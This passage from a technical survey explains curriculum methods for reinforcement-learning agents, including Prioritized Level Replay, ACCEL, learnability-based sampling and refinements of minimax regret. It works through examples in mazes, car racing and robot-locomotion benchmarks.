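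An agent's prediction errors are small on levels it always solves or always fails, because it learns to predict the outcome. They are largest on levels it solves some of the time. Jiang and colleagues expected that replaying the levels with the largest errors would keep the agent training at the edge of its ability, without anyone having to label levels by difficulty. The method, usually shortened to PLR, only needs an identifier for each level, such as a random seed, so that it can load the same level again. It doesn't need to control how levels are built.

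Before each attempt, the program chooses at random between a new level and a stored one. If it chooses a stored one, it picks level $i$ with probability

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The first term depends on each level's rank by score, where rank 1 is the highest score. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the program favours the top ranks. The second term depends on staleness, $c - C_i$, which is the number of attempts since the agent last played level $i$. Here $c$ counts all attempts so far, and $C_i$ is the value of $c$ when the agent last played that level. The coefficient $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

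With four stored levels and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They sum to 25/12, so the score term gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Suppose the agent last played these levels 1, 4, 5 and 10 attempts ago, and that $\rho = 0.3$.

| Rank | From score alone | Attempts since last played | From staleness alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
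| 2 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The lowest-ranked level now has about the same chance as the second. This matters because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. A maze that was far too hard a million steps ago may now be just solvable, and the only way to find out is to try it again. In the experiments, PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both terms. A finished agent doesn't change, so retrying a level in testing would only reduce the effect of luck on the score.

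Because the formula uses ranks, the top level gets the same weight whether it leads by a little or a lot. A low temperature still concentrates replay on the highest-ranked levels. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Jiang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the top level gets 99.9% of the score term. It may not stay on top for long, since every replay updates its score.

Those experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that build their levels from random seeds. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. With the average test return under uniform sampling scaled to 100, PLR scored 128, an image-augmentation method called UCB-DrAC scored 130, and the two together scored 176. PLR alone produced a statistically significant improvement in 10 of the 16 games. In the maze game, PLR and uniform sampling both averaged 5.5.

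Jiang and colleagues also tested PLR on grid-world tasks whose levels had known difficulty grades, which were hidden from the program. PLR moved towards harder levels as training went on, although in the hardest task this shift began only after about 4,000 updates. Agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels of that task did better on new levels than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion available.

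The original version stores every level it has played, which is practical for 200 levels but not for billions of mazes. For larger sets, the same paper describes a fixed-size buffer that holds only the top-scoring levels, which later work adopted. In *PACE* (2026), for example, a new level replaces the lowest-scoring one in the buffer if it scores higher. The replay formula has changed little, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same ranks and staleness term. The score varies more between papers. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for instance, describes a version based on the error of each one-step prediction.

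### Updating the policy only on replayed levels

Half of the levels a PLR agent trains on may be new random ones, most of which are poor training material. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues proposed robust PLR, in which the agent still attempts new levels so that the program can score them, but updates its policy only after replayed levels.

Discarding data from random levels can help because training on them can favour a policy that does badly on hard levels. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 on every level. A careful policy gets 0.8 everywhere, while a quick one gets 0.9 on random levels and 0.3 on the hardest maze. If nine out of ten training attempts are on random levels and the tenth is on the hardest maze, the quick policy averages 0.84, so training favours it even though its largest regret is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the careful policy.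 If the agent learns only from the hardest maze, training favours the careful policy, which gets 0.8 there instead of 0.3.

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a game between an agent and two teachers. With probability $p$, the agent faces a level from a curator that always picks the highest regret, and otherwise it faces a random level. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is within

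$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

of the smallest achievable, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. In the maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is $2(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.9, the agent's largest regret is at most 0.2 above the minimum. When $p$ is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is already the largest regret possible, so the theorem promises nothing. If the agent never learns from random levels, $p$ is effectively 1, and at equilibrium the agent plays a minimax regret policy.

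Like the theorem for PAIRED, this result is limited because nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that the curator has access to the true regret of every level. In practice, the curator has only the levels found by random sampling and must estimate their regret. For robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues replaced the original score with two that are closer to regret. Positive value loss counts only outcomes that are better than predicted, while MaxMC compares the prediction with the best return the agent has achieved on that level.

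The experiments support the change. On the car-racing task, where half of all attempts were replays, robust PLR learned from half as much data as ordinary PLR and made half as many updates, yet it drove significantly better on the Formula 1 tracks. It also beat ordinary PLR in mazes, but there both agents made the same number of updates, so the robust agent needed additional attempts for scoring. Both versions of PLR needed well under 250 million steps to overtake PAIRED agents that had trained for 3 billion. The robust agents had learned to approximately follow the wall on their right.

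REPAIRED combines the two approaches by using PAIRED's trained generator instead of a random sampler and giving each of the two agents its own replay buffer. The agents are updated only on replayed levels. REPAIRED did better than PAIRED in mazes and car racing, though it did worse than plain random sampling on the Formula 1 tracks.

### ACCEL: making small changes to stored levels

Replay can only reuse what random sampling finds. Once an agent has mastered the mazes that turn up, the sampler may take a very long time to produce a harder one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore build new levels out of old ones, as POET does, but train a single agent. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), works like this in the maze:

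1. The program fills part of the buffer with simple levels, here empty rooms with a start and a goal.
2. At each round it chooses at random between new levels and replay. The agent attempts any new level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.
3. On a replay round, the agent attempts a batch of stored levels and updates its policy.
4. The program picks the levels in that batch that the agent now finds easiest, measured by return minus estimated regret. It makes a handful of random changes to each, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
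5. The agent attempts the edited levels, again without learning from them. The program scores them and stores those with high estimated regret.

An edited level that enters the buffer can later be edited again, so the changes accumulate. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations. Agents from every training stage they examined could solve the 27th generation, but only the two most experienced agents did well on the 63rd.

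Editing works if regret changes gradually from one level to its neighbours, which Parker-Holder and colleagues state as their key assumption. This is often reasonable, because a small edit leaves most of a maze unchanged and the agent can reuse most of the skills that worked before. In their mazes, the return for reaching the goal is 1 minus the fraction of the 250 allowed steps used. If a new wall lengthens the best route from 12 steps to 16, the best return drops only from 0.952 to 0.936. The edited maze is worth practising because the agent now has to look for the way round and may sometimes fail. Small edits can also require quite different behaviour. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three relatives of one maze that look much the same from the start, but in one the goal is to the left and in another the left-hand path is blocked.

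The assumption fails when every route to the goal passes through the same tile and the new wall lands there, dropping the best return to 0 in one step. No single wall can do this in an empty room, but the risk grows as edits turn open space into corridors. If a maze has 20 such tiles among its 169, one randomly placed wall has a 12% chance of sealing off the goal, and five have about a 47% chance. The same discontinuity undermines the proof behind SHED, but it matters less here because ACCEL scores every edited level before storing it, so a sealed maze normally wastes only one attempt. The program is also unlikely to choose a sealed maze for further editing, because it tends to select levels with a high return.

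In the walking task, an edit raises or lowers one of eight terrain settings by a fixed or random amount. A slightly higher stump is usually only slightly harder to cross, until it is too high for the robot to get over.

### What editing added

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with earlier methods on 12 unseen mazes and six walking courses. A score of 300 on a walking course is nearly perfect.

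| Method | Mazes: success rate | Walking: average return |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| Random levels | 0.62 | 61 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 | about 0 |
| Lowest-return adversary | 0.05 | about 0 |

The maze averages come from five training runs per method, and the walking averages from ten. Three of the test mazes were also used to choose the settings, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. Chung and colleagues later measured a much narrower gap between ACCEL and random levels. Starting from simple levels made little difference in the mazes but a large one in walking, where most random terrain is far too hard for an agent that has just begun training.

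On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, more than ten times the area of the training mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR's agents 25%, while the other methods failed. On mazes of 101 by 101 tiles, success rates fell to 8% for ACCEL and 4% for robust PLR.

A separate experiment shows that the edits were responsible. When the program replaced each edited maze with a freshly sampled one, average success fell from 0.79 to 0.58. An editor trained by reinforcement learning to increase estimated regret reached 0.74, so random edits did at least as well. These figures come from agents halfway through training.

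ACCEL used about 2 billion simulation steps for the walking task and ran on a single graphics card. The paper puts this at less than 0.5% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.05% in another. When ACCEL was run with POET's terrain settings, its buffer gradually filled with terrain in POET's hardest category. The agent solved only 12% of newly sampled terrain from that category, compared with 1% for PLR. The other 88% is hard to interpret because some of that terrain may be impassable. The category is defined by minimum stump height, gap width and roughness, so crossing one terrain in it doesn't show that another can be crossed.

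Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested their agents on six settings for which POET had found solutions. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, but average success ranged from 0 to 12%. This comparison is also imperfect, because POET had solved one fixed terrain for each setting, whereas ACCEL's agents faced a new randomly generated terrain on each attempt.

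Editing can reduce the variety of levels. In a small grid world with pools of lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues traced the highest-regret levels back to their ancestors. With a smaller buffer and no new random levels, a much larger share of these levels came from just ten ancestors, and the agents did worse on test levels. A tester who used ACCEL to look for failures could likewise end up with many mazes that all expose the same weakness.

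### An impossible level in the buffer

Suppose random sampling produces a maze whose goal is walled in. The maze looks ordinary from inside, so the value function predicts a return of 0.6, but the agent gets 0. PLR's original score counts errors in either direction, so this large error puts the maze at the top of the ranking. The agent then replays the maze and fails every time, and the value function's prediction gradually falls towards 0. The score falls with it, and the maze drops down the ranking until a higher-scoring level replaces it.

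This correction works only if the value function can distinguish the sealed maze from solvable ones. The agent sees only a small part of the maze at a time. If the sealed maze looks like several solvable ones for most of an attempt, the predicted value settles between the values for failure and success. The error then never disappears, and the maze can stay in the buffer.

The scores that robust PLR uses are less likely to be high on unsolvable levels, because an outcome worse than predicted doesn't raise them. MaxMC, for example, subtracts the predicted return from the best return achieved on the level. On a sealed maze the best return is always 0, so any positive prediction gives a negative score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* confirms that both scores tend to be low on unsolvable levels, although the same tendency makes them favour levels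 the agent already solves most of the time.

Positive value loss can still be misleading if the predictions fluctuate during an attempt. Suppose the agent turns into a corridor of a kind that usually leads to a goal, and the predicted return jumps from 0.2 to 0.7. Thirty steps later, time runs out and the prediction drops to 0. The score gives less weight to errors further in the future. If the weight shrinks by 5% per step, the later drop of 0.7 counts for only 0.15 at the moment of the jump, which leaves a positive error of 0.35. The maze gets a high score even though the agent never received a reward. *PACE* argues more generally that errors in the value function can distort the scores of both PLR and ACCEL. The score proposed in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* is also vulnerable to predictions that are too high, so the method sets the score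 to zero whenever a level appears unsolvable.

Levels decided by chance are harder to get rid of than impossible ones. On the level with the door that opens half the time, true regret is 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, but the return is always 0 or 1, so under the original score the error stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains. MaxMC has the same problem because the best return so far is 1 and the prediction never rises above 0.5.

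The buffer also discards some levels that a tester would want. If an agent never reaches the goal of a solvable maze, it learns to predict failure there, and the maze's score falls just as a sealed maze's does. This does little harm in training, since sampling or editing may produce a similar level later, but a tester who looked only at the final buffer would miss the levels on which the agent always fails. It would be safer to record every failed level before the buffer discards it. For mazes, a shortest-path search could then identify the solvable ones.

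## Scoring levels: regret estimates and learnability

Replay and editing help only if the program scores levels well. In place of true regret, PLR and ACCEL use scores calculated from the agent's own attempts and predictions.

### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Both common substitutes rely on the agent's value function $V$. In the formulas, $o_t$ is the agent's observation at step $t$. Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how far an attempt went better than predicted:

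$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\;0\Big), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(o_{k+1}) - V(o_k)$$

The surprise at step $k$, $\delta_k$, is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. For each step $t$, the program adds up the surprises from $t$ onward, giving less weight to distant ones through the discount $\gamma$ and a second factor $\lambda$. It replaces negative totals with 0 and averages the results over the attempt's steps.

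Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{max}$:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

Both formulas treat $V$ as an accurate estimate of the agent's average return, but they substitute different quantities for the best policy's return. PVL uses outcomes of the current policy that beat the prediction, which is why Jiang and colleagues called it highly biased. MaxMC uses the agent's highest return on the level so far, which is a good substitute only if the agent has at some point played the level nearly as well as possible.

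Both scores can miss a large regret. Suppose an agent always takes a long route through a maze and gets 0.4, while the shortest route would give 0.9. If the value function correctly predicts 0.4 throughout, the agent never does better than predicted, and its best return so far is also 0.4. Both scores are therefore 0, but the true regret is 0.5.

### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, compared the two substitutes with a simpler quantity. If the agent succeeds on a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

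$$p\,(1-p)$$

The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much its success rate could still rise. Their product roughly measures expected improvement. It is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent's results are. Rutherford and colleagues took the definition from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed in two simple learning settings that picking the level with the highest learnability gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

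The product $p(1-p)$ arises as a slope when a policy has a single parameter $x$ and its success rate follows the logistic curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A small change in $x$ therefore affects the success rate most when the agent succeeds half the time, and very little when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

| Success rate $p$ | $1-p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
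| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of speed, the true regret on any solvable level is $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of success. Regret is therefore highest on solvable levels where the agent always fails, but learnability is 0 on those levels.

### What the substitutes selected

Rutherford and colleagues tested the substitutes in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot crossing a map of 11 by 11 metres. The robot senses obstacles up to 6 metres away with a laser scanner and knows the direction of its goal. They took the best agent from their PLR runs with MaxMC, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again on each level, in ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared the average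 scores with the success rates.

MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as levels it solved only sometimes. These correlations come from a single trained agent and are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it states that the substitutes correlate with success rate.

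The contents of the level buffers are stronger evidence. The next table gives averages over training and across three runs. The last two rows cover Sampling for Learnability, which Rutherford and colleagues developed in response.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
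| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Sampling for Learnability, all random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Sampling for Learnability, selected levels | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The agents trained with PLR and ACCEL mostly replayed levels they had already mastered. Learnability in their buffers was about as low as in a random sample of levels, and it was also low among the 50 highest-scoring levels. The random levels had a median success rate of 0.99 but a mean of only 0.69, so the agent almost always solved most of them and almost never solved most of the rest. PLR and ACCEL seem to have discarded many of the levels the agent almost never solved and kept the easy ones.

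Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, though they didn't test this directly. They think its predictions are poor because the robot sees only part of the map and can't tell how hard the rest will be. A small calculation shows how this could work. It assumes a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, ignores discounting, and considers only the prediction at the start. It compares a value function that predicts the agent's success rate on each level with one that can't tell levels apart and always predicts 0.6.

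| Success rate | True regret, if solvable | PVL, accurate $V$ | MaxMC, accurate $V$ | PVL, $V$ always 0.6 | MaxMC, $V$ always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With accurate predictions, a success beats the prediction by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$, so average PVL is $p(1-p)$, while MaxMC equals true regret on any level the agent has solved at least once. With the constant prediction, every success beats the prediction by 0.4, so average PVL is proportional to the success rate and is highest on mastered levels, while MaxMC is the same for every level the agent has solved at least once.

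### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability, or SFL, avoids the value function and measures success rates directly. In single-agent JaxNav it repeats three steps:

1. The program samples 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without any learning.
2. It calculates the success rate on each level and keeps the 100 levels with the highest $p(1-p)$.
3. It trains the agent for 50 updates on levels drawn at random from those 100, then discards them and starts again.

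In Minigrid, the maze environment, the program keeps 1,000 levels, and each training batch is half stored levels and half new random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a stricter test, worst-level success, which they call the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success. They sample 10,000 random levels on which the goal is reachable and run the trained agent ten times on each. They then pick the $\alpha$% of levels on which that agent did worst, so $\alpha = 1$ gives its 100 worst levels. Some levels look bad only because the agent was unlucky, so they run it again on the chosen levels and report the average success from the new runs alone. The test exposes each agent's weaknesses on the sampled levels, including ones that people designing test mazes by hand might not think of.

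In single-agent JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates across all 10,000 levels. On the worst levels, SFL did better than random sampling, PLR and ACCEL over a wide range of $\alpha$. In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but SFL did clearly better on the worst levels. That advantage disappeared when the levels had at most 30 walls instead of 60. SFL also beat PLR and random sampling in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules, goals and layout all vary.

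SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, so Rutherford and colleagues also swapped scores between the methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. This supports their view that the score was the main weakness of the earlier methods.

The exact shape of the score mattered less. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5, while one that peaked at 0.99 did badly. A score that gave the same value to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than learnability but still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's advantage therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

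### When 1 − p works

Rutherford and colleagues also ran SFL with $1-p$ as the score and sampled only solvable levels. This version, which they call Perfect Regret, was the only method to match SFL on both the worst JaxNav levels and the hand-designed ones. The same score did badly when they also allowed impossible levels.

On an impossible level, $p$ is 0, so $1-p$ is 1, the highest possible score, although true regret is 0. The program therefore fills its buffer with impossible levels, just as a lowest-return adversary would. The oracle version avoids this because it also uses whether each level's goal is reachable, which doesn't require the best policy. In a navigation task, a path search can determine this, but many other environments have no such check.

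Another variant used $1-p$ but gave a score of 0 to any level the agent had failed on every attempt. It needs no outside knowledge, and it did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid. It also discards solvable levels that the agent has never solved. For testing, $1-p$ with a real solvability check is a better score than learnability, which is highest for levels the agent already solves half the time.

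Perfect Regret trains agents well even though it gives its top score to levels the agent never solves. This may be partly because JaxNav also gives small rewards for moving closer to the goal, so the agent can learn something from a failed attempt.

### Luck, cost and rare successes

As Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge, SFL applies only to deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails. When outcomes depend on chance, inconsistent success no longer shows that the agent has something to learn. On the earlier level with the door that opens half the time, learnability is 0.25, the highest possible value, but the agent has nothing to learn. SFL would keep selecting this level whenever it appeared in the sample.

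The method also needs many extra attempts to score levels. In JaxNav, scoring took 10 million simulation steps for every 6.6 million steps of training. A run took only 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary PLR, because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel and the scoring attempts required no learning. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, the same number of attempts could be impractical.

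Learnability estimates based on a few tries can miss hard levels. If an agent solves a level 5% of the time, the chance of no success in ten tries is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The measured learnability is then 0, the same as for an impossible level. It would take 59 tries to bring this chance below 5%. Even if the success rate were known exactly, the level's learnability would be only 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum.

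Researchers who train language models face the same problem. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, used learnability to choose training questions and reached higher final test accuracy, in as little as a third of the training steps. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much a model's success rate on a problem changed between one encounter with it and the next. The rate rose by 0.16 to 0.18 if the model had solved the problem between one and six times in eight, but by only 0.05 and 0.02 at the two ends of the scale. The gains are almost flat in the middle, whereas $p(1-p)$, which the paper says they follow, more than doubles between one success in eight and four. They look more like the score that treated all partly solved levels alike. The paper also notes that when the model solves a problem only a few percent of the time, fewer than half of its groups of sixteen attempts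 contain a success.

Mazes with a key and a locked door show why missing rare levels matters. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can walk around the door, so only a few levels require the key. An agent that hasn't learned to use keys fails those every time. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports that SFL did poorly on these mazes in its experiments, and suggests this is because learnability depends only on the final outcome.

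### Better estimates of regret

Samvelyan still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge. A generator may concentrate on levels where the agent does badly by chance, or overlook levels the agent would learn from. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a new estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), that uses the whole attempt. If the predicted return rises to 0.7 when the agent enters a promising corridor, but the agent then takes a wrong turn and finishes with 0.2, MNA counts the 0.5 drop as regret, while PVL counts only the earlier rise.

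If the value function's predictions are exact and the environment is deterministic, some policy could have followed the agent to the corridor and then played as well as predicted, so the best policy must earn at least 0.7. Neither condition is guaranteed. On the level with the unreliable door, an accurate value function predicts 0.5, so each attempt where the door is shut shows a loss of 0.5 that no policy could have prevented.

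PLR and ACCEL both did better in ordinary mazes with MNA than with PVL or MaxMC. In the key-and-door mazes, PLR did extremely poorly with the old scores but became the best of the replay methods with MNA. But MNA counts a level as unsolvable if the agent has never solved it, so, like SFL, it misses hard levels that the agent has yet to solve.

*TRACED* keeps PVL and adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts the environment's next state. It proves that, with the right weight on this term, the upper bound on the error in estimated regret is smaller than for PVL alone. The guarantee is limited because the bound also contains a constant that the new term doesn't reduce, and a smaller upper bound on the worst error doesn't mean that the typical error is smaller.

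In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness of regret methods, which is that nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. In their method, NCC, the generator is a list of probabilities, one for each stored level. After each round, NCC raises the probabilities of high-scoring levels, with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, while the agent learns much more slowly. Monette and colleagues prove that training then finds a policy that small changes can't improve against the generator's best response. The result is local, so a very different policy might still have lower regret. The proof also assumes a fixed set of levels and a score that rises exactly as the agent's return falls, which is true of regret but not of learnability. Their practical version breaks some of these assumptions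 because doing so worked better.

In Minigrid, where true regret could be calculated, NCC with regret strongly outperformed every other method, including NCC with learnability, on the worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where regret had to be estimated with PVL, NCC improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability. Together with the Perfect Regret result, this suggests that regret is a good target but the estimates of it are weak.

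Monette and colleagues also extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. They take the standard deviation of returns on a level, which is the natural extension, and multiply it by a bell curve centred on the average return across all stored levels. The curve lowers the score of unusually easy or hard levels. They added it because, in several environments, returns varied widely on levels where agents did very poorly. With this score, SFL and NCC both did better than PLR with MaxMC in Craftax, a survival game with many possible achievements. The extension still assumes a deterministic environment.

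### Scores based on progress

Other methods, including SHED, measure whether the agent is improving. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes learning progress as the change in an agent's performance on a task over a set period, counting deterioration as well as improvement. An impossible level scores 0 because performance never changes. The level with the unreliable door should also score 0, but only if the program measures performance precisely. If the true success rate is 0.5, the measured rates from two sets of ten attempts will differ by about 0.18 on average through chance alone.

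*PACE* avoids repeated measurements by scoring a new level from a single attempt. The program uses that attempt to make a provisional update to the policy, scores the level by the squared size of the parameter change divided by the step size, and then undoes the update. If the update follows the exact gradient of the agent's expected return, this score approximates the improvement on that level. In the one-parameter example above, the score is proportional to the square of $p(1-p)$, so it would rank levels in the same order as learnability.

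Real updates come from noisy samples, though, and the noise also changes the parameters. When the unreliable door happens to open, the update reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time, so the level gets a positive score although the agent has learned nothing useful. *PACE* still reports strong results. On 12 test mazes, its average over the middle half of results was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the best of the other methods. In Craftax its lead was smaller, at 0.694 to 0.618, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The experiments did not include SFL, so they don't show whether parameter change is a better score than learnability.

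Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compare scores more directly. They trained five simulated four-legged robots on uneven terrain, with five training runs for each method. Three pairs of methods differ only in the score: robust PLR with PVL or learnability, ACCEL with enlarged edits and the same two scores, and standard ACCEL with PVL or learning progress. The table gives success rates on terrain types the robots never trained on.

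| Robot | Robust PLR: PVL / learnability | ACCEL, enlarged edits: PVL / learnability | ACCEL: PVL / learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 55.1% / 55.9% | 59.0% / 54.8% | 57.5% / 55.3% |
| Go1 | 38.3% / 40.5% | 42.2% / 41.4% | 45.1% / 40.4% |
| Go2 | 24.1% / 24.8% | 25.8% / 22.8% | 33.4% / 23.0% |
| Barkour | 37.0% / 45.2% | 41.6% / 37.2% | 38.3% / 30.1% |
| Spot | 10.2% / 15.4% | 13.8% / 14.7% | 17.1% / 9.0% |

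Learnability did better than PVL on all five robots with robust PLR but worse on four of the five with ACCEL. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. Learning progress did worse than PVL on every robot in these tests, although on easier random terrain it did clearly better on Go1 (64.0% vs. 53.7%).

PVL works much better in these experiments than it did in JaxNav, possibly because of the value function. Gilewicz and colleagues gave it a scan of the ground around the robot, which the policy doesn't receive, so that scores based on its predictions could distinguish between terrains. This is consistent with Rutherford and colleagues' suspicion that PVL failed in JaxNav because the value function received too little information about the map. Training the same robots with and without the scan would test this explanation.

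## Solvable levels on which regret cannot be reduced

The problems with regret described so far come from estimating it. But a program that calculates regret exactly can still spend most of a training run on useless levels, even if all of those levels are solvable.

### A fork with a hidden goal

Suppose a corridor forks and the goal lies at the end of one branch. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, but the two levels look the same from the fork. The agent has time to try only one branch, and it gets a reward of 1 if it finds the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

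Each level is easy for a policy made for it alone, such as always turning left on the left-hand level, which earns 1. But the agent has to play both levels with the same policy. If it turns left with probability $q$, its return is $q$ on the left-hand level and $1-q$ on the right-hand one. These add up to 1, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 on both. An agent that tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each level, so its regret on each is also 0.5.

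Now add some ordinary mazes where the agent gets 0.6 and could learn to get 0.9.

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret | Regret that training could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, goal on either side | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary mazes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret-seeking generator picks a fork because regret is 0.5 there and 0.3 in the mazes. If the agent starts to favour the left branch, regret on the right-hand level rises above 0.5, so the generator picks that level and training pushes the agent back towards an even split. The larger of the two regrets never falls below 0.5, so the generator never picks the mazes and the agent stops improving. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Minimax regret doesn't favour better performance in the mazes, because the largest regret is 0.5 whether the agent's regret there is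 0, 0.3 or 0.5. Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues doesn't help either, since no single policy succeeds on both forks.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives the usual argument for regret, that it filters out degenerate scenarios because their regret is always zero. This is true of the sealed maze but not of the fork, because regret compares the agent with a policy that in effect knows where the goal is. Regret even depends on how the designer describes the game. If the program tosses a coin to place the goal after the level has begun, the best policy for that level also averages 0.5, so regret is 0, although the agent faces the same guess.

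*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates the two parts of regret. For a mix of levels $\Lambda$, let $U_\Lambda(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ and $G_\Lambda(\pi)$ its average regret. Then

$$G_\Lambda(\pi) = \big[\max_{\pi'} U_\Lambda(\pi') - U_\Lambda(\pi)\big] + \min_{\pi'} G_\Lambda(\pi')$$

The bracket is how far the policy falls short of the best single policy for the whole mix, and training can remove this shortfall. The last term is the regret that even the best single policy has. On an even mix of the two forks, turning left and turning right do equally well, so every policy that picks a branch averages 0.5. The bracket is then 0 and the last term is 0.5, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

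*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information causes unavoidable regret only where the agent can't distinguish situations that require different actions. If both branches led to the goal, the agent could turn either way without loss.

Forks can also mislead testers. A shortest-path search shows that each level is solvable, and repeated attempts show that the agent fails about half the time, but these failures are not evidence of a weakness in the agent. To rule out a fork, a tester would need to check whether another possible level looks the same up to the decision and requires the opposite choice.

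### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues propose to keep the minimax regret policy where it matters and improve it everywhere else. Their solution, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, comes from a series of games:

1. The agent and the generator play the ordinary regret game to equilibrium. In the example, the generator ends up choosing only forks, and the agent learns to toss a coin there.
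2. The agent's behaviour is now fixed in every situation that can arise on those levels under its current policy. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far in the attempt.
3. The generator loses access to the levels it has already used, and the two play again. The agent can change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 left open.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until some generator has used every level.

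In the second game, the generator picks the mazes and the agent reduces its regret there from 0.3 to 0, while its regret at the forks stays at 0.5. In general, the largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise from one game to the next, because the agent can always keep its old policy. Its regret on the earlier levels doesn't change, because it behaves there as before. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy.

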